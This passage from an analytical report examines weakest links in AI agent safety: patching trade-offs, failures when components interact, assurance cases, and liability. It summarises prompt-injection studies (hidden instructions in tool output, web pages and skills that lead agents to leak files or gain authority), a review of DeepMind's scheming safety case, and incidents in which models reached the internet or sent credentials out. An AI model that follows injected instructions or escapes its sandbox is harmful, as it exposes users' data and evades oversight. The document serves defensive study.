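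Whether to test an update before installing it depends mainly on how exposed the component is. Suppose an untested update has a 3% chance of breaking a safety property, either through an error or because someone has tampered with it. Two days of testing would lower this to 0.5% but leave the old flaw open in the meantime. If a successful attack and a bad update would do equal harm, the approximate total risks are as follows.

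| Component | Install at once | Test for two days first |
|---|---|---|
| Open to the internet, 2% chance of a successful attack per day | 3% | 4% + 0.5% = 4.5% |
| Internal only, 0.1% chance per day | 3% | 0.2% + 0.5% = 0.7% |

In this example, testing first is safer whenever the daily chance of attack is below 1.25%. If a quicker test could give the retailer the same assurance in half a day, testing first would be safer even for the exposed component, with a total risk of about 1.5%.

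US policy now makes a similar distinction. CISA (2026) directs federal agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer low-risk ones. Priority depends on whether the system is exposed, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control they would gain. The Langflow flaw announced in March meets all four criteria on a server open to the internet. Agencies must in some cases also check whether someone broke in before the patch, because patching a flaw does not remove an intruder who has already used it.

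No fixed waiting period would have suited all the cases from 2026. A company that waited a day before installing any new version would have avoided the tampered releases of LiteLLM, Mistral's kit and Guardrails AI, all of which researchers or registries caught within hours. The same delay would have left a Langflow server vulnerable when the attacks began. It makes sense to hold back routine updates for a few days but install urgent security fixes as soon as someone has confirmed that the new version comes from the maintainers and fixes a published flaw, because an attacker could label a tampered release as an urgent fix.

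A company can also stop using the component until it has tested the fix. VPN Central notes that CISA's earlier rules gave federal agencies this alternative when they could not repair a flaw by the deadline. The retailer could switch off its agent for a day and have staff answer the emails, though replies would be slower. An organisation with no staff left to take over the work would find this much harder.

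## Failures where components and organisations meet

A deployed system can break its safety property even when every component works as designed, with the right settings, narrowly scoped keys and all patches installed. Suppose the retailer's warehouse software splits a purchase into two orders when some of the goods will ship later. The harness and the payment key apply the 50-pound limit to each order number, as their specifications require. A customer who returns everything can collect 40 pounds on each half, or 80 pounds on what the retailer considers one order, without anyone's approval.

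### Accidents without a failed component

In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that a growing number of accidents come from interactions among parts that each work as intended. Her earlier book calls these "component interaction accidents", in a passage quoted in *System safety* (2018). She explains that traditional tools, including fault trees, assume that accidents come from component failures, and accepts that many still do.

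Software is the main reason for the change. A valve wears out, but a program keeps running as written, even where that is unsafe. Leveson attributes most software-related losses to errors in the requirements. Either the developers made wrong or incomplete assumptions about the controlled system, or they did not plan for a state it later entered. Before the explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant, for example, features deliberately included in the control software made the reaction harder for operators to control.

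Leveson therefore treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person or a program, acts on a model of a process's current state and updates that model from feedback. If the model is wrong, the controller can act unsafely even though nothing has broken. The retailer's harness records 40 pounds refunded, which is correct for the order number but wrong for the purchase.

### The interface as a link

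One reply is that the connection between two components is itself a link, which engineers can specify and check. In *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security*, Chong, Guttman and colleagues (2016) observe that engineers build computer systems in layers, each on the assumption that the layers below behave correctly. Security failures frequently occur when a lower layer does not behave as the engineers of a higher one assumed. A rigorous interface specification states what the maker of a component must produce and what its users can rely on.

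On this view, the retailer did have a faulty link, the assumption that a purchase keeps one order number. An analyst can add the failure of that assumption to the fault tree as an event I that is enough by itself to cause T, so T = S + G + HK + I. If the warehouse splits orders every week, I is by far the weakest link.

However, the analyst has to think of the assumption before adding it, and the documents on refunds might not mention the warehouse at all. Chong and colleagues acknowledge that formal methods rule out only the gaps that a model can express, and they list guarantees for whole systems as an open problem. Research on agents has not solved it. According to *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026), existing work mostly considers one harness component at a time, although software engineers have long tested combinations of settings for faults that no single setting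 causes.

Designers can sometimes remove a whole class of mismatches without predicting each one. *Beyond Normal Accidents* gives the example of male and female adapters, which reduce wiring errors. The retailer's payment service could count refunds against the customer's original card payment, so that the limit would hold no matter how the warehouse renumbered the order.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that checking components separately cannot replace checking them together. The proof uses a set of capabilities A and rules of the form "everything in S together gives T". The closure cl(A) is everything that A leads to when the rules are applied until nothing new appears, and A is safe if cl(A) contains nothing forbidden. Let u₁ be reading customer records, u₂ sending email to any address, and f sending customer records out of the company. If the only rule is {u₁,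 u₂} → {f}, then

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe;
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which is safe;
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

Two agents with one capability each (u₁ and u₂) would both pass a safety check, but connecting them would make a leak possible. In fault-tree terms, u₁ and u₂ form a minimal cut set of size two, so neither is a single point of failure.

Spera acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is old. The conclusion that better component design cannot repair the problem is too strong. If the second agent could write only to the customer who had emailed it, it would no longer have u₂. A company could also check two agents before connecting them, because Spera's algorithm computes the closure quickly once someone has listed the rules. Listing the rules is the hard part. Of 900 recorded tasks from public benchmarks, 42.6% included a step that needed several capabilities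 at once. Joint rules are therefore common, although the figure does not measure how many of them lead to harm.

### Protocols and the bridges between them

Agents increasingly communicate through published protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and the Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A) lets agents delegate work to one another. A company that uses both needs a bridge, software that carries content between them.

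Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, examined five protocols, first separately and then in pairs. For each pair they proceeded as follows:

1. They extracted the requirements from each protocol's documents and kept a link from each requirement to its source text.
2. They translated the requirements into TLA+, a language that describes a system as a set of states and permitted steps.
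3. They added the steps that a bridge could take, and the security obligations that should hold across it.
4. A program called a model checker searched the possible sequences of up to 12 operations. When a sequence broke an obligation, the program returned the shortest such sequence as a counterexample.

The model checker found counterexamples to 30 of the 43 security obligations across the eight composed models. The pairing of MCP with A2A violated seven of its nine obligations, and two linked A2A systems violated two of four.

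In one counterexample for MCP and A2A, a tool returns text containing a hidden instruction. The bridge between the two protocols passes the text on as part of a task for other agents. It then follows the instruction and causes an agent to receive more authority than its original grant allowed. Neither protocol's records show the whole sequence, because the bridge lies outside both.

This is only partly a case of sound parts failing together. MCP's specification requires servers to clean tool output, but when Zheng and colleagues tested its standard software kit, all five of their malicious texts passed through unchanged. A2A did meet its specification, which sets no limit on passing authority along.

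The security company Snyk reported an attack that comes closer. An agent uses one MCP server to fetch web pages and another to convert files. A hidden instruction on a page leads the agent to read a private file through the second server and send its contents out through the first. Zheng and colleagues describe the servers as functioning correctly, and every message between them is valid. Snyk sensibly advises companies to harden and isolate each server, but the system lacks a rule that text from the web must not authorise the agent to read a file and send it out. That rule does not belong to either server, since the program that runs the agent chooses the tools and the user interface may handle consent.

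Zheng and colleagues also recorded who was responsible for each control in four of the protocols. They found 32 gaps, including 18 where the specification assigned the duty to someone but the software kit had no means of carrying it out. Only one security control, an identity check in the Agent Network Protocol, had both an owner and working enforcement. No protocol made anyone responsible for securing a bridge, so a researcher who finds a flaw there may have nobody to report it to.

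The figure of 30 out of 43 does not estimate how often real deployments fail, because Zheng and colleagues chose the obligations, some of which the protocols had never promised to meet, and checked only two of the eight pairings against actual software. Still, the method supports the reply to Leveson. Each step a bridge takes in the model requires a listed right, such as the right to add text to an agent's instructions, so a counterexample identifies a right that the designer could remove. Once someone has listed a bridge's rights, engineers can check the bridge like any other component.

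### Pairing a model with a harness

A company that assembles an agent usually chooses the model and the harness separately. In *AGENTS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) tested whether choosing a safe model is enough. They turned 76 office tasks into 328 cases by planting a malicious instruction in one place, such as an uploaded file, a web page, a skill or the agent's memory. They then ran each case once on each of the 20 pairings of four harnesses with five models, a total of 6,560 runs.

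For each case, they specified in advance what would count as unsafe, for instance a protected value appearing in an email. In some cases an attempt was enough, even if something blocked it. They report four measures:

- The attack success rate is the share of all runs that were unsafe.
- The conditional attack success rate leaves out inconclusive runs, and safe runs in which the agent neither demonstrably met the planted instruction nor explicitly defended against it.
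- The safe handling rate is the share of conclusive runs in which the agent explicitly defended itself or met the instruction without doing anything unsafe.
- The task completion rate is the share of runs in which the agent produced the work that the user wanted.

The conditional rate, which leaves out safe runs with no confirmed contact and no explicit defence, can change a comparison considerably. With the model Qwen3.7-Plus, the OpenClaw and Hermes harnesses have almost identical conditional rates. OpenClaw's overall attack success rate was lower, at 46.3% compared with 51.2% for Hermes, mostly because it had 57 of the excluded runs and Hermes had 38. The table gives the conditional rate for every pairing.

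| Model | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 58.1% | 58.0% | 60.8% | 63.9% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 64.7% | 61.4% | 69.4% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 71.2% | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 91.0% | 82.7% | 84.2% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 90.7% | 91.2% | 90.5% |

Qwen3.7-Plus was the safest model in every harness, but even its best pairing was unsafe 58% of the time. A company also could not choose the harness separately from the model. Hermes was about five percentage points safer than Claude Code with MiniMax-M3, but about seven points less safe with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Comparing the two harnesses with only one of these models would have led the company to pick the less safe harness for the other model.

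Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety depends on how the harness and model work together "rather than on either component alone". In their own results, however, the model seems to matter more than the harness. The conditional rate ranged from 60% to 91% between models when averaged over harnesses, but only from 73% to 79% between harnesses when averaged over models, and the harnesses' margins of error overlapped. The three safest models also ranked in the same order in every harness, unlike in *HarnessRisk*, where rankings could change substantially.

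These results also count against a broad reading of *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper that argues that safety depends primarily on how models are connected. It studies groups of models that pass judgements to one another, where an early mistake can spread to the rest. Its conclusion may hold for those groups but not for a single agent in a harness.

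Attack success depended more on the route by which an instruction reached the agent than on the harness. Hidden instructions succeeded 98.7% of the time through skills and 46.5% through tool services. Some of that difference comes from the tasks, but success rates still differed by an average of 41 percentage points between routes in a smaller comparison that matched the task, the method and the intended harm. A company that has tested its agent against malicious web pages therefore knows little about how the agent would respond to malicious skills.

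Overall, 68% of runs were unsafe, but every case contained an attack, so this figure is not a rate for ordinary use. More worryingly, agents completed the user's task in 97% of the unsafe runs, so a manager who looked only at the finished work would have had little reason to suspect anything.

### Who pays for protection

When two firms share a system, each may spend too little on protecting it. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, models this with firms that choose their own levels of effort. Firm i gains vᵢ if the system works and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort xᵢ. The chance P that the system works rises with F, the combined level of protection, but by less and less. Each firm maximises P(F)vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ. Varian distinguishes three cases:

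- With total effort, F = x₁ + x₂, as when a city wall is as strong as the sum of its builders' work.
- With the weakest link, F = min(x₁, x₂), as when attackers cross the wall at its lowest point.
- With the best shot, F = max(x₁, x₂), as when there are several walls and only the highest matters.

In the total-effort and best-shot cases, the firm with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the other relies on it. The weakest-link case works differently:

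1. If firm i could set the level of protection for both, it would stop at the level x̄ᵢ where one more unit of effort gains it no more than the unit costs, so vᵢP′(x̄ᵢ) = cᵢ. A firm with more to gain per pound of cost has a higher x̄ᵢ.
2. Effort above the other firm's level is wasted, because only the minimum counts. Each firm therefore matches the other, but never goes above its own x̄ᵢ.
3. Any equal level from zero up to the smaller of x̄₁ and x̄₂ is stable. Both firms prefer the highest of these, so Varian takes it as the likely outcome.
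4. The firm with the lower ratio of benefit to cost thus sets the level for both.

Suppose a system works with probability P(x) = x/(1 + x) when each firm puts in x units of effort. Each unit costs a firm 1, and a working system is worth 196 to a laboratory and 4 to its supplier. The laboratory would like 13 units from each firm, but the supplier stops at one, so the system works 50% of the time. Nine units each would maximise their combined payoff, and the system would then work 90% of the time. Moving from one unit each to nine would gain the laboratory 70.4 and cost the supplier 6.4. The laboratory could pay the supplier to do more and keep most of the gain, provided it could verify the work.

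The shortfall occurs because the firms have different stakes. Varian finds that if all the firms have the same costs and benefits, they choose the best level without any payment, however many there are.

Irregular, the evaluation firm whose open network let AI models from four laboratories reach real systems, looks like a natural test of the weakest-link model. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* puts its staff at about 35 and its value at 450 million dollars in September 2025, which makes it far smaller than its clients. Its size alone does not show that it had the least to gain or that it set the level of protection for everyone.

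That account fits the facts poorly. Safe testing is Irregular's whole business, so it had much to lose relative to its size. The structure was also closer to best shot than to weakest link. Irregular could have closed the network alone, and any laboratory that tested the connection could have alerted Irregular to a fault that also affected the others. This is roughly what happened in July, when Anthropic discovered the problem first.

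The repair also took little effort. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that Irregular had not configured the isolation controls and corrected this the same day. Even a firm with little at stake would probably have made such an easy repair if it had known of the fault. Varian's model assumes that each firm correctly anticipates the other's effort, but Irregular and its clients misunderstood each other. Free riding may still help to explain why nobody looked, since checking every environment takes time and each laboratory could suppose that the supplier had done it.

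The model also leaves out the organisations that the AI models broke into. If a working system is worth v₃ to outsiders, the best level of protection rises to the x that satisfies (v₁ + v₂ + v₃)P′(x) = c₁ + c₂. The firms' choices do not change, because neither bears the outsiders' losses.

Outsiders also could not find out how far the problem extended. Irregular declined to answer when Martin asked in August whether other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

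### Liability and contracts

Making one firm pay for every failure does not solve the weakest-link problem. If the supplier had to compensate the laboratory in full, the laboratory would lose nothing in a failure and have no reason to make any effort, so the minimum effort would fall to zero. Varian shows that a negligence rule works better. Under this rule, a court sets a standard of due care, and a firm that falls below it pays the other's losses.

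In the example, the court would set the standard at nine units. A supplier below that level would bear the whole loss of 200, so each extra unit of effort up to nine would gain the supplier more than it cost. Going above nine would gain it nothing, because the laboratory would also stop there.

A contract can set a similar standard. Anthropic now requires outside evaluators that run cyber tests in their own environments to block internet access by default, allow outside connections only to the model, and verify the configuration before every evaluation. Both firms can check whether a supplier has met these terms, which would be much harder with a general promise to take care.

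Martin describes significant questions about legal liability for the incidents as unanswered. Existing law covers some of the relationships between suppliers and deployers:

- The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 25 May 2018 and which Britain kept in its own law after leaving the EU, requires a written contract when one company processes personal data for another. Both companies must keep the data secure. This would cover the retailer and any outside supplier that handles its customer records.
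- The EU's AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Deployers will have to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A refund agent would not normally count as high-risk.
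- The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and can make the maker of a defective component liable as well as the maker of the finished product. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, so it would not help a company whose systems a model had broken into.

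## How an assurance case represents a weakest link

If one statement in an assurance case is false and nothing backs it up, the argument fails. A reader can therefore use the case to look for weak links before an accident or attack exposes them, provided the case includes the relevant assumptions.

### A case for the records property

The retailer's engineers turn the records property into the top claim that, for the next three months, no customer record will leave the company except in a reply to the customer it belongs to. They have also decided to give the agent the narrow credentials, issued for one email at a time. The table shows their case, with invented test numbers.

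| Claim | Support | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Reply claim: no reply contains another customer's data | The access claim or the filter claim, either of which is enough | The two share no cause of failure |
| Access claim: the model sees only the sender's orders | The database refused 200 requests for other customers' orders, and 1,000 simultaneous conversations stayed separate | The harness identifies the sender correctly |
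| Filter claim: the output filter blocks every reply containing another customer's data | The filter stopped all 500 test replies | The live filter runs in the mode that the engineers tested |
| Network claim: the servers can connect only to the mail and payment services | Test connections to 50 other addresses failed | Nobody has changed the network rules since |
| Software claim: no outsider can take control of the servers | On 1 March, no installed version had a published flaw | No later or undiscovered flaw lets an attacker in |
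| Custody claim: logs stay on the company's servers, and staff copy no records out | Storage settings and a review of staff access | Staff keep to the rules when nobody is checking |

The reply, network, software and custody claims must all hold, because each covers a different way for a record to leave. The engineers also need a side-claim, a statement that justifies inferring the top claim from these four. Here the side-claim is that a record has no other way to leave.

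A defeater is a specific reason to doubt some part of a case. Suppose a reviewer enters three of them:

- **An open network route.** Last week an engineer opened the network to install an update and forgot to close it. The network claim is false and has no backup, so the top claim fails too.
- **An over-broad credential.** The harness still uses the support manager's old database key, which opens all 500,000 orders. The access claim fails. The reply claim survives because of the filter, and so does the top claim, but the filter is now a single point of failure.
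- **An outdated connector.** The mail connector has a published flaw that lets outsiders run code on the server. The software claim fails and the top claim fails with it. The filter claim also loses its support, because an intruder on the server could switch the filter off.

The open network and the over-broad key are much worse together. A malicious email could lead the agent to send all 500,000 orders to an outside address, bypassing the filter. The case does not show this, because the top claim fails in the same way whether one record leaves or all of them do. To show it, the engineers would need a separate claim about the largest number of records that could get out.

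In logical form, the top claim follows from

(access or filter) and network and software and custody and side-claim.

This argument fails if the network, software, custody or side-claim fails, or if the access and filter claims both fail. These combinations resemble the minimal cut sets of a fault tree, except that a failed claim means the retailer no longer has a good reason to believe that no record will leave, not that one has left. The case identifies which claims have no backup, but to find the weakest of them the engineers must also estimate how likely each one is to be false.

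### Indefeasibility and residual doubt

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 is the most demanding method for building assurance cases. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) treats an informal argument as an approximation to a deductively valid proof, so if the subclaims are true, the claim above them must also be true. Bloomfield and Rushby also require each step to be indefeasible, meaning that no conceivable new information would change the judgement about it.

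An assurance case can be built from five kinds of step. Concretion makes a vague term exact, as when engineers define "customer record". Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another, as when a claim about the live filter is replaced with one about the tested filter. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, calculation derives one value from others, and evidence incorporation connects a claim to a test or document. Misconfigurations often invalidate a substitution because the tested object and the live one have different settings.

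Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what a test measured from the useful claim that developers draw from it. The retailer measured 50 failed connections, while the useful claim is that the servers can reach only two services. If the network rules block everything except those two services, the failed connections support the claim well. If the rules instead block a list of known bad addresses, the connections might have failed only because the engineers picked addresses from that list. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask how strongly the evidence supports a claim compared with its alternatives.

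Anyone may attach a defeater to any part of the case. The engineers then refute it with an argument of its own, change the system, or accept the doubt as a residual risk. They keep refuted defeaters on file so that later reviewers can see which doubts the team has already considered. *Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a standard form for this record. For the open network route, the retailer's card might list:

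- the network claim as the affected claim;
- any change to the network rules as the trigger;
- an hourly test connection as the monitoring;
- up to an hour of undetected exposure as the residual risk.

Some doubt always remains in an assurance case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) takes three categories of doubt from Bloomfield and Rushby: doubts about the logic, the evidence, and steps that are logically valid but unsound in the actual setting. It adds a fourth category, contextual doubt, which covers conditions outside the developer's control and assumptions about the operating environment. It suggests monitoring the case during operation as one way to manage such doubts.

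The retailer cannot accept the open network as a residual risk, because the open network makes a necessary claim false. It could more reasonably accept the risk of an undiscovered flaw in the mail connector, since nobody can prove that no such flaw exists. Someone still has to estimate that risk and take responsibility for accepting it.

Indefeasibility depends on what the reviewers can imagine. Suppose each refund message to the payment company has a free-text field where the agent could write a customer's address. The side-claim is then false, even if every other claim in the table is true. Engineers who had never looked at that field would have judged the side-claim indefeasible. The standard gives people a reason to search harder, but no way to know when they have found everything.

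### Aviation's single-fault rule

One of the usual safety requirements for civil aircraft, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, is that no single fault may cause a "catastrophic failure condition". A part's failure alone must not bring down the plane, however reliable the part is, so engineers cannot meet this requirement just by arguing that the failure is unlikely.

The Boeing 737 MAX breached the spirit of this rule. Its MCAS software could push the nose down based on a reading from one angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A false reading from one such sensor triggered the software in both fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had rated an MCAS malfunction as less than catastrophic, in part because it expected pilots to recognise and counter it. The single-fault rule covers only catastrophic conditions, so the lower rating allowed MCAS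 to rely on a single sensor. The design's safety then depended on an assumption about how pilots would react.

The retailer can apply the rule to its own case by supposing that each claim is false in turn and checking whether the top claim still holds. It fails if the network, software or custody claim is false. A second firewall, run by the hosting company, would back up the network claim. Few companies could afford to duplicate every safeguard, and a leaked order is far less serious than a plane crash. But the exercise takes little effort, and the MCAS example suggests applying it to severity ratings as well as components.

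### Suppliers' guarantees and integrators' demands

A company that assembles a system from bought components, called the integrator, can build its case partly from its suppliers' cases. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, describe how such modular cases fit together. Each supplier guarantees something about its component, provided that other components meet certain demands. The integrator checks that every demand matches another component's guarantee.

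One example is a component that reports whether a worker is in a certain area. Its supplier guarantees correct reports as long as the input data is free of certain errors, and the sensor's maker can guarantee that. But if the sensor is an infrared camera, the worker's body heat must also be detectable through clothing, which no other component can guarantee. The integrator therefore has to restrict how the system is used, for instance with rules about what workers may wear.

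An unmatched demand does little harm if the integrator notices it and restricts or redesigns the system. It becomes a hidden weak link when the integrator copies the supplier's guarantee into its own case but leaves out the condition. Suppose the maker of the retailer's mail connector guarantees that no outsider can control the connector if it runs behind a firewall that blocks incoming connections. If the retailer's case includes the guarantee without the firewall condition, the software claim will appear supported even when the server has no such firewall.

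A mismatch can also arise when neither side has written anything down, as in the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular about internet access. A modular case would have required Anthropic to state its demand for a closed network and Irregular to state a matching guarantee. The case would not have closed the connection, but it would have made the missing guarantee visible before the first test.

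### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind has published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of a highly skilled person and basic situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances.
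2. Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore cannot cause severe harm, even if it is misaligned.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument with Assurance 2.0 in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people worked on the review for about a day a week over three months. They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and for being unusually explicit about its structure, but found important gaps.

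One gap was that the system's boundary was unclear. The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the model alone or also its harness, memory, tools and safeguards. "Internal deployment" could mean deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Without this information, nobody can judge whether tests of the model alone are relevant to the system in use.

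The reviewers also disputed the first step. In 2012 a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over 460 million dollars. This took only access to a privileged system and a failure of ordinary controls, without any stealth. An AI agent with similar access could do similar damage by mistake. The reviewers add that overly broad tools or leaked credentials could give a model the information and access that DeepMind assumed would require situational awareness.

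In one of the reviewers' scenarios, a researcher tests an agent in a sandbox with a privileged account and unrestricted internet access. The agent collects credentials and sends them outside. The reviewers list stealth and situational awareness as helpful to the agent but not necessary. They published this in April 2026, three months before Anthropic disclosed the incidents at Irregular.

The review includes three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion. Two are against its reliance on test results and on human oversight. The third concerns the lack of assurance about the organisation and its processes, including configuration management, which means recording which version and settings are in use and controlling every change. Developers update frontier models between major releases. The reviewers argue that without controlled changes and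 repeated tests, safety evidence for one version provides no guarantee for the updated version. They cite the CrowdStrike crash as an example.

Old test results can still be informative without guaranteeing anything about an updated model, because a small update will often leave its abilities much as they were. DeepMind also gives a partial answer in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It sets its alert thresholds low enough that, if one model stays below them, it assumes that models developed before the next scheduled test will not reach the dangerous level. The reviewers reply that developers are actively working to improve some of the abilities in question. Such a margin also covers only growth in the model's abilities, so it doesn't help if someone gives the agent a more powerful key or opens its network.

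The reviewers held the case to the standard for deployment, although they could not establish whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or had written it as research. Some of the faults they list are departures from the rules of a method that Bloomfield helped to create, and an argument can be sound without following those rules. The missing system boundary is a more serious fault because it would be a gap under any method.

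### Boundaries, permissions and permitted changes

In August 2026 an overlapping team proposed, as a remedy, that every case should describe the "system-in-context" (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*). The description covers what is inside the assured boundary, what belongs to the environment, what is out of scope, and how the system may change while the claim is in force.

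They tried this on RobotCorp, an imaginary maker of robots that work alongside people. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write its product software. The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months, where unacceptable harm means any death, more than one casualty or a loss above 10 million dollars. The case defines the agent by its model version, scaffold (or harness) and set of permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can no longer merge code into the product and may only propose it until the company has repeated the validation.

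Under this rule, an over-broad credential would count as a change to the assured system and suspend the agent's rights. An open network might not, because RobotCorp's three items do not include network rules, and the case places the wider network in the environment, which the company relies on but does not assure. Unless the retailer adds its network rules and connector versions to the list, two of the three defeaters in its own case could appear without triggering a new check.

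RobotCorp first tried to use DeepMind's case as a supplier's module, but this failed for three reasons. DeepMind's claim covered use inside Google, where it could assume a certain level of oversight. Barrett and colleagues point out that a customer receives the model without that oversight. The reviewers had also taken "severe harm" to mean losses above a billion dollars, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit. Finally, the case contained unresolved defeaters.

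Barrett and colleagues therefore want developers to supply "safety application conditions" with their models. These would list the assumptions the developer's claims depend on and the resulting duties for the customer. Makers of railway signals, car parts and industrial controls already provide similar documents.

The trial tested the method more than it tested any real agent. Most of the evidence for RobotCorp's new safeguards was still "to be gathered", and nobody had derived the target of 1 in 10,000 from anything. Still, the analysis led the team to change RobotCorp's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for further work on the safeguards.

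### Confirmation bias

The people who write a safety case usually want to deploy the system, so they may look for evidence that it is safe and stop when they have enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls such rubber-stamping "paper safety". It also discusses an objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

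Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt's objection applies to cases that developers write after finishing a model. A proper case collects evidence about risks from the start of development until the system is retired, and it can change the design along the way. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. This answers the objection in principle, but it does not show that an AI company under commercial pressure would write its cases that way.

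Independent challenge is a more direct remedy. The reviewers of DeepMind's case set out to show that the system was unsafe, which counteracts the authors' bias but could introduce the opposite one. The review took about four person-months, and the reviewers acknowledge that developers will want a faster process.

Outside evaluators can find more with access to internal material. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will get "deep access" to OpenAI's systems, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Their assignments mainly concern model alignment and how well OpenAI tests and monitors it. ITPro does not describe any of these assignments as an audit of network settings or credentials, the kind of check that would have found the open connection at Irregular.

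### Cases that go out of date

The retailer's network claim was true when the engineers tested it but became false a week later, when someone opened the network. According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), traditional assurance cases assume that the system is fairly stable, that the evidence is fairly stable and that people manage changes. Agents undermine all three assumptions because their code, prompts and tools can change faster than people can revise a case by hand.

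Some changes are also outside the deploying company's control. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many applications depend on a model run by another company, which may update it without notice. The retailer avoids this by running a downloaded model on its own servers, but it still depends on the payment company's software.

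One response is to connect the case to live evidence. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes storing each safety claim as a machine-readable record. The record contains the property, the measure and its value, the test conditions, and a digital fingerprint of the tested component. Software combines these records into a case and blocks any release that breaks the company's safety policy. If the retailer stored a fingerprint of its network rules with the test of the network claim, any edit to the rules would leave the claim without support until someone repeated the test.

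This works only for changes that pass through the release process. An engineer who opens the network by hand on a live server may bypass it. The fingerprint would not have helped at Irregular either, because the connection there had been open from the beginning. The retailer therefore needs to test the live system regularly as well.

An incident at OpenAI shows how much faster live evidence can reveal a false assumption. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September 2026 a model in training reached the internet through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. The first incident at Irregular had taken months to discover. But OpenAI's monitoring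 raised the alert only after the model had reached the internet. A routine test of the connection might have found the misconfiguration before that happened.

Automatic updates create a further problem if the agent helps produce the evidence. Barrett and colleagues give no weight to tests, comments or descriptions written by RobotCorp's coding agent unless something independent of the agent confirms them. They also want the safety case to be outside the agent's permissions, but concede that RobotCorp so far has only a policy requiring this and no mechanism to enforce it.

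### What published frontier cases cover

Published work on safety cases for frontier AI mostly concerns catastrophic harm and model abilities. Besides DeepMind's case, it includes a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks and a sketch of a case based on controlling a model that may be misaligned. Feakins and colleagues find that this literature mostly covers the decision to deploy, with little on earlier development choices or the years of use that follow. Some published arguments also cite test results for a claim without explaining why the results support it.

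More developers are adopting safety cases, including OpenAI, which announced its use of them in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). But Barrett and colleagues report that frontier developers do not yet provide component safety cases that customers could build on. A company like the retailer must write the claims about its own keys, network rules and connectors, and also guess the conditions under which the developer's claims about the model hold.

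## How confidence in the parts combines into confidence in the whole

The retailer's case for the records property requires five claims to all be true: the reply, network, software and custody claims, and the side-claim that a record has no other way to leave. Suppose the engineers are 99% confident in the reply, network and custody claims, 95% confident in the side-claim, and only 90% confident in the software claim, because an undiscovered flaw might let an attacker in. These figures are degrees of belief, not component failure rates, although much of the arithmetic is the same. The engineers' confidence in the top claim could be anything from 82% to 96%, depending on the rule they use to combine the figures.

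### The weakest-link principle

A simple rule sets confidence in the whole equal to confidence in the weakest claim, here 90%. Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, argues that a deductive argument, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion, is as strong as its least justified premise. Pollock extends the rule to defeasible arguments, whose conclusions a reasoner must withdraw if new information undermines them. Each inference in such an argument has its own strength, so the weakest link may be an inference instead of a premise.

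The case for the rule rests on an example from engineering:

1. An engineer calculating the size of a bridge girder will readily use a hundred independent measurements.
2. If each measurement is 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%.
3. If justification worked like probability, the engineer could not justifiably rely on the result.
4. The engineer can rely on it, so justification does not work like probability.

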